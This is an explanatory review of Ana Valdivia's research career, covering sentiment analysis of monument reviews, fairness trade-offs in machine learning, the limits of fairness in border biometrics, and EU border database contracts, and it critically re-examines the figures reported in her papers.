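# Ana Valdivia: career and research from Granada to the Oxford Internet Institute

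## Who is Ana Valdivia, and what did the Granada doctorate cover?

Ana Valdivia is a mathematician and computer scientist who studies how data and artificial intelligence affect people, governments and the environment. She is Departmental Research Lecturer in Artificial Intelligence, Government and Policy at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford. The institute's *Research Programme on AI, Government and Policy* page places her work between computer science and the social sciences, and describes its subject as datafication and algorithmic systems. Datafication means turning people, actions and places into data that institutions act on, as when a border agency stores a traveller's fingerprints and checks them at the next crossing. She currently researches the AI supply chain, which runs from mining through chip manufacture and data centres to electronic waste.

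Valdivia has a first degree in mathematics from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona. She then took a master's in data science and computer engineering and a doctorate in machine learning and natural language processing (computing that deals with human language) at the University of Granada, according to the staff profile *Ana Valdivia* at King's College London. By the summer of 2017 she had the master's and a research fellowship in Granada's computer science and AI department, and she defended her thesis in February 2019. She has also been a fellow of Data Science for Social Good, a University of Chicago programme, where she worked on a project with the education ministry of El Salvador. Pupil numbers there had been falling for several years. The aim, according to the programme's *Identifying Factors Driving School Dropout and Improving the Impact of Social Programs*, was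 to find out what makes pupils likely to leave school so that the ministry could target its social programmes better.

Before King's, she worked as a data scientist in the private sector. *How fair can we go in machine learning?* (2020), a June preprint she wrote with Javier Sánchez-Monedero and Jorge Casillas, gives her affiliation as Trilateral Research in London. At King's she was a research associate in the Department of War Studies, working on SECURITY FLOWS, a European project about digital border security. Oxford's Social Sciences Division says in *Winners of Teaching Excellence Awards 2025 announced* (2025) that she joined the Oxford Internet Institute in 2022. She was still at King's on 1 June 2022, so she moved after that date.

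That June date comes from a 2022 King's College London notice, *War Studies research associate receives Turing Post-Doctoral Enrichment Award*. It announced that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, would fund a workshop Valdivia was organising on social justice, climate change and AI. The British Academy funded the research on supply chains with a grant in 2023. In 2025 Oxford gave her a Teaching Excellence Award for early-career academics for her course on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. She was also a visiting research fellow at University College London that year. She is an associate editor of the journal *Big Data & Society* and has been elected to the Young Academy of Spain, which has 50 places and five-year terms, according to I3A, an engineering institute at the University of Zaragoza.

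### The thesis

Valdivia's work on algorithmic fairness came after her doctorate, which was on a different subject. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether an algorithm's decisions or errors fall unequally on different groups, and how to correct this. Her fairness preprint with Sánchez-Monedero and Casillas appeared more than sixteen months after she defended the thesis, and the bibliography *Ana Valdivia*, an online index of her computer science papers, lists nothing on fairness before it.

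Valdivia's thesis, *Sentiment analysis-based methods for cultural monuments* (Valdivia García, 2019; the record uses both her surnames), is about sentiment analysis, which uses software to label a text as positive, negative or neutral. Researchers had been applying such software to restaurants, products and films since the early 2000s, and she argued that they had neglected cultural heritage. A monument's staff cannot read tens of thousands of online reviews. She set out to deal with contradictions between the available programs, detect neutral texts, and summarise opinions so that a manager can use them.

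Valdivia's doctorate grew out of her master's project, *Sentiment Analysis For Touristic Attractions*, for which she collected TripAdvisor reviews of the Alhambra, the palace complex above Granada. She gave each review two labels, one based on the visitor's own score and the other produced by CoreNLP, a language toolkit from Stanford University. Her doctorate focused on comparing these two kinds of label.

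### Ratings against software

*Sentiment Analysis in TripAdvisor* (Valdivia, Luzón and Herrera, 2017) made that comparison with more monuments and more programs. M. Victoria Luzón taught software engineering at Granada, and Francisco Herrera led the university's research group on soft computing and intelligent information systems. The three gathered reviews of the Alhambra, the mosque of Córdoba and the Sagrada Familia in Barcelona. TripAdvisor asks each reviewer for a score from one "bubble" (terrible) to five (excellent). The researchers counted one or two bubbles as negative, three as neutral, and four or five as positive.

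Then they ran the text of the reviews through four programs. Bing (unrelated to the search engine) looks words up in a list of about 6,800, each marked positive or negative. SentiStrength also uses a word list, which people annotated and machine learning refined. Syuzhet is a package for the statistical language R. CoreNLP uses a neural network trained on some 215,000 labelled examples, and it can in principle account for a "not" that reverses the meaning of the words after it.

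More than 90 percent of visitors to the three monuments gave four or five bubbles. SentiStrength and Syuzhet produced a similar overall spread of positive and negative labels, but they missed many of the unhappy visitors, whom a manager most wants to find. At best, SentiStrength identified about 57 percent of the negative reviews and Syuzhet about 45 percent. Both also labelled roughly 20 percent of the positive reviews as negative. Bing and CoreNLP identified more of the negative reviews, but they mislabelled over 30 percent of the positive ones.

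That last figure is worse than it sounds because so many reviews are positive. If 900 of 1,000 reviews are positive, a program that misreads 30 percent of those 900 raises 270 false alarms, and there are at most 100 real complaints to find.

The rates for unhappy visitors also seem to be based on very few people. For one of the monuments, the four programs labelled 14.29, 28.57, 57.14 and 71.43 percent of one-bubble reviews as negative. Those are exact sevenths, so there may have been as few as seven such reviews. The broad finding that the programs and the ratings often disagree doesn't depend on these cases, but the rates aren't a sound basis for ranking the programs.

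The software's reading and the visitor's score may disagree because the software misread the text. Or the visitor may have loved the building but spent the whole review complaining about the ticket queue, in which case the software read the text correctly and the score is a poor guide to it. Valdivia and colleagues gave considerable weight to the second explanation. They observed that people often write negative sentences under a good score and positive ones under a bad score, and they advised researchers to stop using the score as the label for the whole review.

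The comparison alone can't establish this, though it is plausible. Someone would have had to read a sample of the reviews and decide which label was right, and the study has no such check. There is also some tension in the argument, because the error rates above are calculated as if the visitor's score were correct, while the conclusion is that the score can't be trusted.

### Voting on what is neutral

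Valdivia next combined the programs. Erik Cambria of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, who had edited the magazine department in which the TripAdvisor study appeared, joined as a co-author. *Consensus vote models for detecting and filtering neutrality in sentiment analysis* (2018), by Valdivia, Luzón and colleagues, focuses on neutral texts, which many researchers ignored on the grounds that they carry little information. The Granada group treated them as noise that makes positive and negative texts harder to tell apart, and reasoned that removing them first would improve the performance of a classifier (a program that learns to sort texts into classes).

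Neutral texts were hard to identify because the programs rarely agreed on which ones were neutral. The group took 500 texts from each of nine collections, including tweets by Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, film reviews, food reviews, posts from a running forum, and TripAdvisor reviews of the Alhambra and the Sagrada Familia. They ran six programs on all 4,500 texts and rescaled the results to run from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), counting anything between 0.4 and 0.6 as neutral. At least one program rated 78.64 percent of the texts neutral, but all six agreed on only 0.33 percent, or 15 texts. Of the 500 Alhambra reviews, CoreNLP rated 239 neutral and VADER rated 16 neutral.

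The remedy was a weighted vote. The group measured how close each score p was to the neutral point, 0.5, with the function 1 − α|p − 0.5|, where α is 1 or 2. The function peaks at 1 when p is 0.5 and falls towards both ends. They then tried several ways of using this closeness to merge six scores into one. The version with the best average results took the mean of only the three scores closest to 0.5. They removed any text whose merged score fell between 0.4 and 0.6.

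To see how strict this is, suppose the programs score a review at 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. The ordinary average is 0.725, which is clearly positive. But the three scores nearest to neutral average 0.50, so the review counts as neutral and is removed, even though half of the programs rated it highly positive.

After filtering, the group trained two standard classifiers on the remaining texts. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive text above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

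| Classifier | Best single program, average AUC | Best vote, average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.644 (Bing) | 0.716 |
| XGBoost | 0.569 (VADER) | 0.669 |

Valdivia and colleagues concluded that the vote beats any single program, which is true on average but not in every test. On the Alhambra reviews with the support vector machine, CoreNLP alone reached 0.895 and the winning vote 0.845, while a different voting formula reached 0.941. On the two collections of film reviews, XGBoost with the winning vote did worse than random guessing.

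Two reservations are more serious. First, the filter discards on average about 215 of every 500 texts, and 281 of the 500 for the Alhambra. A monument's managers might well object to losing more than half of their reviews. Second, there is again no human reader to check the labels. The classifiers had to predict labels that came from the programs or from the vote, so each method was tested against its own labels. A higher AUC shows that the vote's labels are easier to predict from the words in the text. It doesn't show whether they are closer to what the visitors meant, and the group acknowledged this gap by proposing, as future work, to have experts label the texts.

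### One score from two

The consensus vote leaves out the visitor's own rating, which Valdivia, Hrabova and colleagues included in *Inconsistencies on TripAdvisor reviews* (2019). They studied reviews of six Italian and Spanish monuments and found the familiar pattern of good ratings on reviews that contain complaints. They proposed a single index that combines the visitor's rating and the program's score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product.

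The geometric mean is a sensible choice here because it is closer to the lower score than an ordinary average is, so a complaint lowers the index more. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a delighted visitor (1.0) whose text scores 0.25 gets an index of 0.5, where the ordinary average would be 0.625. The group applied this index to "aspects", the particular things a review mentions, such as the staff or the tickets. The index therefore combines the general mood of the visit, taken from the rating, with the tone of the passage, as scored by the program.

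They reported that the index fixes the inconsistencies. It replaces each review's two numbers with one, but any average would do that. A 0.5 might come from a happy visitor who used harsh words or from a program that missed a joke, and the index doesn't distinguish between these cases.

The remaining part was the summary for managers. *What do people think about this monument?* (Valdivia, Martínez-Cámara and colleagues, 2020) focused on negative reviews. Eugenio Martínez-Cámara was also a member of the Granada team, and Luzón, Cambria and Herrera were again co-authors. DaSCI, Granada's data science institute, describes the method in *Opinion analysis* as deep learning followed by subgroup discovery, which searches for rules that pick out groups of cases with something unusual in common. The aim was to show a monument's managers which aspects need improving. They would probably have found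 this the most useful part of the doctorate.

Language models, which learn from very large bodies of text before anyone gives them a particular task, have since replaced word lists in much of sentiment analysis. Viñán-Ludeña and de Campos (2022) were already using one called BERT on tourism posts in *Discovering a tourism destination with social media data*. Voting is still in use. *A majority voting framework for reliable sentiment analysis of product reviews* (2025) combines the labels of several tools to produce training data for deep learning models.

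Valdivia later described her doctoral research differently. The thesis abstract presents the inconsistencies as a gap for better methods to close, and the new methods as consistent enough to help cultural institutions make decisions. According to her profile at King's College London, the same research helped to expose that "emotional technologies show strong inconsistencies". Her results support this for the programs she tested, although requiring six programs to agree within the same narrow band is a demanding test, and some were built for tweets and other short messages. "Emotional technologies" is a much broader term that would normally include software said to read feelings from faces or voices, and the Granada papers tested only text.

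## Why did Valdivia move from optimising fairness to criticising it?

In her Granada work on TripAdvisor reviews, Valdivia merged two conflicting numbers into one. In *How fair can we go in machine learning?*, published in a journal in 2021, she and her co-authors measured a classifier's error and its unfairness to a protected group separately, so that people choosing a classifier could see the trade-off between them. By December 2021 she was arguing that this kind of measurement draws attention away from what a system is for.

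SECURITY FLOWS, the border project at King's, supported Valdivia's work on both papers. She doesn't explain the change of direction in either, but the most likely reason is that her subject changed. The earlier paper uses standard datasets on income, credit, promotion and crime. The later one is about biometrics at borders, where she came to see the purpose of the system as the main injustice.

### Searching for the trade-off

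Valdivia, Javier Sánchez-Monedero of Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab and Jorge Casillas of the University of Granada objected that most methods for fair machine learning return a single model. A developer sets a limit on unfairness and the method finds an accurate model within it, but the developer doesn't learn how accurate a model could be under a slightly different limit. The three wanted the whole Pareto front, which is the set of models that can't be made fairer without losing accuracy or more accurate without losing fairness.

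Suppose model A has an error of 0.30 and an unfairness of 0.12, model B has 0.33 and 0.08, and model C has 0.35 and 0.10. B has lower error and lower unfairness than C, so C is not on the front. A and B are both on the front, and choosing between them is a matter of judgement.

Valdivia and colleagues defined error as 1 − √(TPR × TNR). TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of actual positives that the model gets right, and TNR is the same for negatives. This definition penalises a model that ignores the rarer class. In one of their datasets, about 16 percent of people were rearrested for a violent crime, so a model that predicts "no" for everyone is right about 84 percent of the time, but its TPR is 0 and its error is 1. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' false-positive rates. For reoffending, the false-positive rate is the share of people who were not rearrested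 but whom the model had marked as likely to be.

The researchers searched for the front with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. Each candidate was a list of five settings for a classifier, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree (a model that sorts cases through a chain of questions). The program trained a model with each list and measured its error and unfairness on data held back from training. It favoured candidates that no other candidate beat on both measures, mixed their settings to produce new candidates, and changed some settings at random. The researchers ran 300 generations of 50 candidates and repeated the search 10 times with different random splits of the data. They did this for decision trees and for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

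The five datasets were:

- Adult: 32,561 Americans, with the task of predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year
- German: 1,000 people and their credit risk
- ProPublica: 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, and whether police rearrested them within two years
- ProPublica violent: 4,743 people from the same records, counting only rearrests for violent crimes
- Ricci: 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, and their results in a promotion exam

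The protected attribute was age in the German data and race in the others. The Ricci dataset was so easy to predict that the researchers left it out of most of the analysis.

### Checking the gains

The Florida records allow a comparison with COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica published the data in 2016 and argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Valdivia and colleagues reported that their decision trees matched COMPAS's level of error and improved on its fairness by 67 percent for any rearrest and 71 percent for violent rearrest.

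The paper's own tables show much smaller gains. For any rearrest, unfairness is 0.1475 with COMPAS and 0.0987 with the trees, a cut of about 33 percent. Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.67, but this is the share of unfairness that remains, not the reduction. For violent rearrest, unfairness falls from 0.1390 to 0.0992, a cut of about 29 percent. The paper's conclusion repeats the mistake by putting the improvement at about 70 percent.

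The same slip affects the comparison between the two kinds of classifier. The researchers took the most accurate model on each front and compared it with one halfway along (a quarter of the way for Adult). These are the corrected figures on the test data:

| Dataset | Trees: rise in error | Trees: cut in unfairness | Logistic regression: rise in error | Logistic regression: cut in unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
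| Adult | 6% | 19% | 17% | 29% |
| German | 10% | 34% | 18% | 59% |
| ProPublica | 8% | 46% | 27% | 84% |
| ProPublica violent | 13% | 47% | 28% | 71% |

Logistic regression now seems to gain more fairness, but it starts out less fair. On the ProPublica data, its most accurate models have an unfairness of 0.386, compared with 0.129 for the trees. It makes more sense to compare the two at a similar level of unfairness. On the violent-crime data, trees reach an unfairness of 0.055 with an error of 0.374, while logistic regression reaches 0.058 with an error of 0.427. The other three datasets show the same pattern, so one of the paper's main findings, that trees gain fairness with a smaller loss of accuracy, still holds. Valdivia and colleagues suggested that this is because trees can divide people into finer groups.

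The most accurate trees still had less error and less unfairness than COMPAS on both sets of records. COMPAS's own score was one of their 12 inputs, though, so the experiment shows that adding to COMPAS can improve on it, but not that a model built without that score would do better.

The fairest models on the front are less useful than they look. On the ProPublica data, the fairest logistic models have an error of 0.81. A coin toss does much better, because it gets half of each class right, for an error of 0.50, and on average treats both groups alike. Very low unfairness also tended not to carry over to new data. The fairest trees on that dataset had an unfairness of 0.003 on the data that guided the search and 0.030 on the test data. They were also large, with about 467 leaves (end points) on average, against about 50 for the most accurate trees. The researchers had chosen trees partly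 because people can read them, but people would struggle to understand a tree with 467 leaves.

Valdivia already had doubts about how much this work could achieve. In discussing future research, the paper concedes that "technology interventions alone will not address social injustice", then proposes more measures of fairness and more protected attributes.

### Three criteria that conflict

That concession is the main subject of *There is an elephant in the room* (Valdivia, Corbera Serrajòrdia and Swianiewicz, 2022). Júlia Corbera Serrajòrdia and Aneta Swianiewicz were at King's, where an undergraduate research scheme supported their work. The paper is about biometric verification, which checks whether two samples, such as fingerprints, faces or vein patterns, come from the same person. The system scores the similarity of each pair of samples and counts the pair as a match if the score is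 above a threshold. A genuine pair comes from one person and an impostor pair from two.

They took three criteria from the literature on algorithmic fairness:

- Equalised odds: the true match rate (the share of genuine pairs that the system matches) is the same in each group, and so is the false match rate (the share of impostor pairs that it matches).
- Statistical parity: the system matches the same share of all pairs in each group.
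- Predictive parity: the same share of the system's matches is genuine in each group.

Other researchers had proved that criteria like these conflict in machine learning generally, and Valdivia and colleagues applied the argument to biometrics. If t is the true match rate, g is the share of a group's pairs that are genuine, and m is the share of the group's pairs that the system matches, then by Bayes' theorem the share of matches that are genuine is t × g / m.

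Suppose that equalised odds and statistical parity both hold, so t and m are the same in two groups. The groups' predictive values then differ by t × (g₁ − g₂) / m. This difference is zero only if the two groups have the same share of genuine pairs, or if t is zero, which means the system never recognises anyone. Otherwise, the three criteria can't all hold together.

A hypothetical system has a true match rate of 99 percent and a false match rate of 0.1 percent in two groups. Genuine pairs make up 50 percent of comparisons in one group and 20 percent in the other. The system matches 49.55 percent of the first group's pairs (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.001) and 19.88 percent of the second's (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.001). Of those matches, 99.9 percent and 99.6 percent respectively are genuine. Equalised odds holds exactly and predictive parity very nearly holds, but statistical parity fails by about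 30 percentage points.

It's hard to see who has been treated unfairly here. The system makes mistakes at the same rate for everyone, and it matches fewer pairs in the second group because fewer of those pairs come from the same person.

Equalised odds and statistical parity can conflict even without predictive parity. The share of pairs that a system matches is f + g × (t − f), where f is the false match rate, t is the true match rate and g is the share of pairs that are genuine. If t and f are the same in both groups but g differs, the groups can have equal shares of matches only when t equals f, which means that the system matches strangers as readily as it matches a person with themselves. So no system better than chance can satisfy both criteria when the groups have unequal shares of genuine pairs. Valdivia and colleagues list a perfect system as an exception to their result, but a perfect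 system matches exactly the genuine pairs, so it too fails statistical parity when those shares are unequal.

Those shares also depend on the test's design. In a dataset about reoffending, the records determine what share of people were later rearrested, but in a verification test the researcher chooses how many genuine and impostor pairs to compare, and can use the same proportion for every group. A system with equal error rates would then meet all three criteria.

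Valdivia and her co-authors nevertheless conclude in the abstract of the 2022 paper that biometrics "will be always biased". They may have had some doubts. The word "always" at the start of the political section in the preprint of the same title (Valdivia, Corbera-Serrajòrdia and Swianiewicz, 2021) became "generally" in the published version, though it remains in the abstract and the conclusion. The proof supports only the narrower claim that no useful system can meet all three criteria when the shares of genuine pairs differ.

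### The finger-vein experiment

To show the conflict in practice, Valdivia and colleagues tested four systems that recognise people by the veins in their fingers. An earlier study had compared the averages and spreads of similarity scores between groups and found no statistically significant bias in these systems. Valdivia and colleagues objected that this comparison leaves out error rates, which depend on the threshold.

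Valdivia and her co-authors could obtain only one of the four public datasets because the links to the others were broken. It holds 1,440 images from 60 people, 90 percent of them European, so the "non-European" group is only six people. One of the six is labelled "Mulatto", which they rightly criticised as a colonial term. They compared people up to 45 with older people, men with women, and Europeans with non-Europeans, and called a system unfair if a difference between groups exceeded 5 percent.

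At a strict threshold, with an overall false match rate of 0.1 percent, predictive parity mostly held and the other two criteria mostly failed. The largest gap was in one system, where women's and men's false match rates differed by 421 percent. This must be a relative difference, since rates can't differ by 421 percentage points, and the rates themselves are tiny. If the men's rate were 0.04 percent, the women's would be about 0.21 percent. Such a gap could matter in a system that makes millions of comparisons, but 60 people are too few to measure it well. The race comparison for another system met both equalised odds and predictive parity within the 5 percent limit, although the authors described all four systems as consistently unfair.

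At a second, very lenient threshold, the results reversed. Equalised odds and statistical parity mostly held, while predictive parity failed, with gaps of 47 to 53 percent between age groups. One sentence in the paper mistakenly states the opposite, contradicting the table and a later paragraph.

The lenient threshold is also a strange place to test fairness. The authors set it close to the point where a system rejects no genuine pair, and the error rates they list for that point are 98 to 100 percent. The systems were therefore accepting nearly every pair, and nobody would run a border gate that way. Match rates are then roughly the same for everyone, and the share of matches that are genuine is just the share of genuine pairs in the test. The large gaps in predictive parity therefore mainly reflect the composition of the test.

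### An accurate match in an asylum case

The political argument starts from a British asylum case. In May 2019 a tribunal refused asylum to a Kurdish man from Iraq, who feared serious harm if he returned. He said he had left Iraq only in December 2017. But a search of Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, returned a record of someone with his identity. The German authorities had taken that person's fingerprints in Dresden in March 2016. The man denied being that person. The judge looked at the photograph on the record, decided that he was, and found that the evidence undermined "the credibility of his entire account". The man appealed and lost.

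Valdivia and colleagues used the case to argue that an unbiased system can still serve an unjust purpose. They wrote that biometrics can't be fair in such settings "even in the hypothetical case of lack of bias". If the match was correct, as the photograph suggests, unequal error rates did not affect the outcome. A system with identical error rates for every group would have returned the same record, and the tribunal could still have refused him. So the researchers' political argument doesn't need the claim that biometrics is always biased, and it would be stronger without it, because a reader who finds the flaw in the proof may well dismiss the rest.

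The case can't show how much the fingerprints mattered, because the judge also relied on the photograph and there were other discrepancies in the man's account. Valdivia and colleagues described borders as places whose purpose is to discriminate. Borders do separate citizens from non-citizens, but the deeper disagreement is about whether that is unjust. Someone who thinks a state may check an asylum seeker's story will regard the Dresden record as relevant evidence. Valdivia and colleagues answered that freedom of movement is a fundamental right and that biometrics has a colonial history, in which a British official in India used fingerprints to prevent fraud. That history is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't settle what a tribunal should do with a correct match.

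They also predicted that fairer biometrics at the border would legitimise refusals of asylum. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether officials and judges would behave that way. Asylum seekers also have an interest in accuracy. If the match had been false, the tribunal would have disbelieved this man because of somebody else's fingerprints.

### What biometrics researchers can measure

Biometrics researchers had dealt with much of the technical argument before the preprint appeared. In *Fairness in Biometrics*, which Valdivia and colleagues cite, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020) called a system fair if its false match rate and its false non-match rate (the share of genuine pairs it rejects) are each the same for every group at a single threshold. This definition requires only equalised odds, so the three-way conflict doesn't arise. They combined the largest gap between groups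 in each rate into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means no gap. However, a system can score close to 1 despite a large gap. In one of their invented examples, a system that rejects 0.1 percent of genuine pairs in one group and 7.1 percent in another scores 0.963.

*Demographic Fairness in Biometric Systems* (Rathgeb, Drozdowski and colleagues, 2021) reported on a series of expert workshops and a survey that 27 of the participants answered. Pawel Drozdowski had also worked on the finger-vein study that Valdivia and colleagues criticised. The experts generally agreed that complete fairness might be impossible, and the report noted that some definitions of fairness are incompatible. But the experts thought that researchers can measure the gaps between groups, and that more accurate systems narrow these gaps because they make fewer errors for everyone.

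The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which reports tests of the program British police then used to search custody photographs, gives this view considerable support. The laboratory searched for people who weren't in the database and counted how often the program returned a false candidate. At one threshold this happened in 0.04 percent of searches for White people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9 percent. At a higher threshold the false candidates disappeared, but the program missed 13 percent of correct matches for Black people and 2 percent for Asian people.

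The National Physical Laboratory tested the replacement program on the same photographs. According to its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the program made no errors for any group across a range of thresholds. Gaps between groups returned outside that range. At a much stricter setting, the program found 95.3 percent of correct matches for Black men and 90.2 percent for Black women.

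These were searches through a database of about 180,000 images, a harder task than verifying one pair. But the test subjects were 401 people in mostly good photographs, and police often start from CCTV or doorbell footage, so the perfect score may not hold in real cases. It does show that a large gap in one program isn't inherent to the technology. Such gaps have serious consequences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that involved a mistaken face match.

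The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) acknowledged the bias in the older program and said that the government had bought the new one. It also stressed that trained staff check every match before police act on it. But Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces had successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. This is better evidence for Valdivia's political argument than anything in the finger-vein experiment, because the police had a fairer option and preferred the one that produced more names.

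## What did the research on algorithms at borders and in courts find?

While Valdivia was writing about biased biometrics, she worked at King's on SECURITY FLOWS, a European Research Council project led by Claudia Aradau. The team studied what happens to border security and democracy when authorities treat more data as the answer to most problems. They worked in France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. They accompanied lawyers and charities, interviewed border officials and migrants, and read court cases and training materials, according to *Why more data is not the panacea for border security*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research-results service.

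The research found that officials often don't collect data about migrants, don't share it, or share it in a form that the next office can't read. Some of the data is on paper. A person's fingerprints may be stored separately in a national police database and in Eurodac.

EU authorities also worry about fragmented data and cite this as a reason to link the databases, a policy they call interoperability. But Aradau concluded that sharing more data doesn't reliably produce better information. Both have a point. Linking helps when two databases each hold half of someone's record, but it can't supply information that nobody recorded, and it spreads outdated records further. Whether to link the databases depends partly on which of these failures are most common, and CORDIS gives no counts. Aradau also called for better oversight of the agencies' dealings with private companies, which Valdivia had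 been tracing through public contracts.

### Who builds the databases

Two EU agencies awarded the contracts. eu-LISA runs the large databases for migration and security, and Frontex is the border and coast guard agency. Border researchers had mostly relied on interviews and fieldwork. The SECURITY FLOWS team built a dataset of the contracts, used code to map which companies worked together, and then read the tender documents closely to see what the agencies were buying.

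Jones, Valdivia and Kilpatrick (2022) presented results from this work in an article for Statewatch, a group that campaigns on civil liberties. Between 2014 and 2020 the agencies committed €1.9 billion to private contractors, about €1.5 billion of it from eu-LISA and €434 million from Frontex. Spending rose sharply from 2017, which the article puts down to policy decisions made after the refugee crisis of 2015, such as giving Frontex a bigger role in deportations and expanding eu-LISA's databases. Frontex signed more contracts, mostly smaller ones, and spent over €100 million on aerial surveillance. These are some of the largest deals the article describes:

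| Agency | Companies | Purpose | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| eu-LISA, 2020 | Idemia, Sopra Steria | Biometric matching, first for the Entry/Exit System | €300 million |
| eu-LISA, 2016 | Accenture, Atos, Morpho | Running the Visa Information System | €194 million |
| eu-LISA, 2018 | Atos, IBM, Leonardo | Other work on the Entry/Exit System | €140 million |
| Frontex | Airbus, Elbit | Drone surveillance at sea | €50 million |

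The three eu-LISA contracts make up about 42 percent of that agency's total. The network maps connect two companies if they bid together or appear in the same tender, and the database builders form the main cluster on the eu-LISA map. Morpho, which shared the 2016 contract, later became Idemia, which shared the 2020 one, so a list of winners counts one business twice and makes the market look broader than it is.

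Jones and colleagues called this an oligopoly and argued that it locks the agency in, because the company that built a database usually gets the work of updating it. The repeat awards fit that explanation, but they would also fit a market in which very few companies can match fingerprints on this scale.

The records also don't show how companies that share a contract divide the money. One of the article's maps credits each partner with the full sum, so the €300 million deal is counted once for Idemia and again for Sopra Steria. The contracts themselves and much of the subcontracting are secret. Jones and colleagues therefore described the regime as relatively transparent to people with the skills to analyse it and unintelligible to almost everyone else. *Unmaking the Frontex PeDRA controversy* uses freedom-of-information requests to study a Frontex programme for collecting data from migrants,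 and also draws on a large set of confidential records.

### The databases in 2026

The Entry/Exit System went live on 12 October 2025, and the countries using it completed the rollout on 10 April 2026, according to eu-LISA's *EES Quarterly Report Q1 2026* (2026). It covers short-stay visitors from outside the EU and replaces passport stamping. Wahl (2026) explains in *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026* that border officers now record each visitor's face, fingerprints and passport details.

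The European Commission argues that the Entry/Exit System provides reliable data and systematically detects overstayers, false documents and false identities. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System* reproduces this argument. The claim about overstayers is easy to believe, since a computer can count the days of a stay, while a passport stamp helps only if somebody reads it.

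The early figures are harder to interpret. By the end of March 2026, the system had recorded over 45 million crossings and over 24,000 refusals of entry, about one for every 1,900 crossings. By 10 April, the Commission was also reporting almost 700 people identified as security threats, according to The Peninsula's *Thousands denied entry since EU's automated border system rollout* (2026). But officers already refused people entry under the old system, and these totals don't show how many of the people refused or identified under the new one they would have missed.

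Eurodac is also expanding under a 2024 EU regulation. From 12 June 2026, the regulation adds facial images to the fingerprints and lowers the minimum age for registration from 14 to six.

In January 2022 Jones and colleagues warned that the draft AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, exempted these large databases from its restrictions. This was broadly right, because the draft exempted systems already in service by a cut-off date. The Act adopted in 2024 replaced this exemption with a delay. AI components of Eurodac, the Entry/Exit System and similar databases that are in service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply.

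The Act also classes several border uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing the risk a traveller poses and helping officials examine asylum applications. This classification brings duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. However, the high-risk category for biometrics excludes systems used only for verification, the kind Valdivia had tested for fairness.

### Where the categories come from

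In *Datafication Genealogies beyond Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Valdivia and Martina Tazzioli, then a politics scholar at Goldsmiths in London, argued that neither better algorithms nor better tests of them would make border data fair. The philosopher Michel Foucault used "genealogy" to mean a history that covers breaks as well as continuities and treats present arrangements as ones that could have turned out differently. A genealogy of data traces who began recording something about people, why they did so, and what changed when others took up the practice.

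The two also drew on Ian Hacking, another philosopher, who argued that classifications help create the kinds of people they describe. For example, nobody is an unauthorised border crosser until a state decides which papers a crossing requires.

Their first archive was that of Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded eugenics. Galton sorted fingerprints by their loops and whorls, hoping to tell races apart. He took prints from 2,082 people and found no pattern peculiar to any supposed race. He recommended fingerprinting in the colonies anyway, arguing that the inhabitants were illiterate, deceitful and hard for Europeans to tell apart. Fingerprinting became a tool of racial rule because of whose prints officials chose to take.

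The second archive, in Nice, holds French police records from the Italian border. A form from 1940 has spaces for nationality, job, parents, residence and fingerprints. The researchers found no racial categories in these records. France instead sorted travellers by nationality through its entry rules. During 1938 it began to require visas from Germans and Austrians, and later from Italians, while Jews were fleeing all three countries. Dutch and British travellers needed only a passport, and Belgians only an identity card.

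People also learned to work around the categories. In the 1960s France couldn't send Yugoslavs back if they had no passport, and police complained in a 1966 letter that travellers were throwing theirs into the customs office toilet. They considered closing the toilet but expected complaints.

These cases show fairly clearly that a bias test can miss discrimination in the rules being enforced. A machine that enforced the 1938 visa rules without mistakes would have had an error rate of zero for every nationality, so it would have passed any test that compares error rates. It would still have admitted a Dutch tourist and turned back a Jewish refugee from Vienna who had no visa.

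The groups themselves can also change. Tazzioli (2024), in *If the border is not a downstream of technology*, observes that Syrians counted as the model of a genuine refugee only from 2015 until the EU's deal with Turkey in March 2016. Abdu (2023), summarising a study of how fairness researchers define race, notes that whether anyone detects discrimination depends on how they draw the categories.

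Valdivia and Tazzioli went further and wrote that datafication "intrinsically can never be fair". Their two archives are not enough evidence for that claim. They chose the colony and the border because racial profiling is blatant there, and they warned against assuming that the past simply continues into the present. A practice with a racist origin can also acquire other uses.

Bias tests can still be useful at the border, too. ETIAS, a planned travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, will screen people using indicators such as age, nationality, education and occupation. The paper gave 2024 as the expected launch year, but VisasNews (2026) reported that the launch was scheduled for the last quarter of 2026. Comparing refusal rates by nationality would be a good way to find out whether the screening discriminates as Valdivia and Tazzioli feared.

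### Scoring domestic violence

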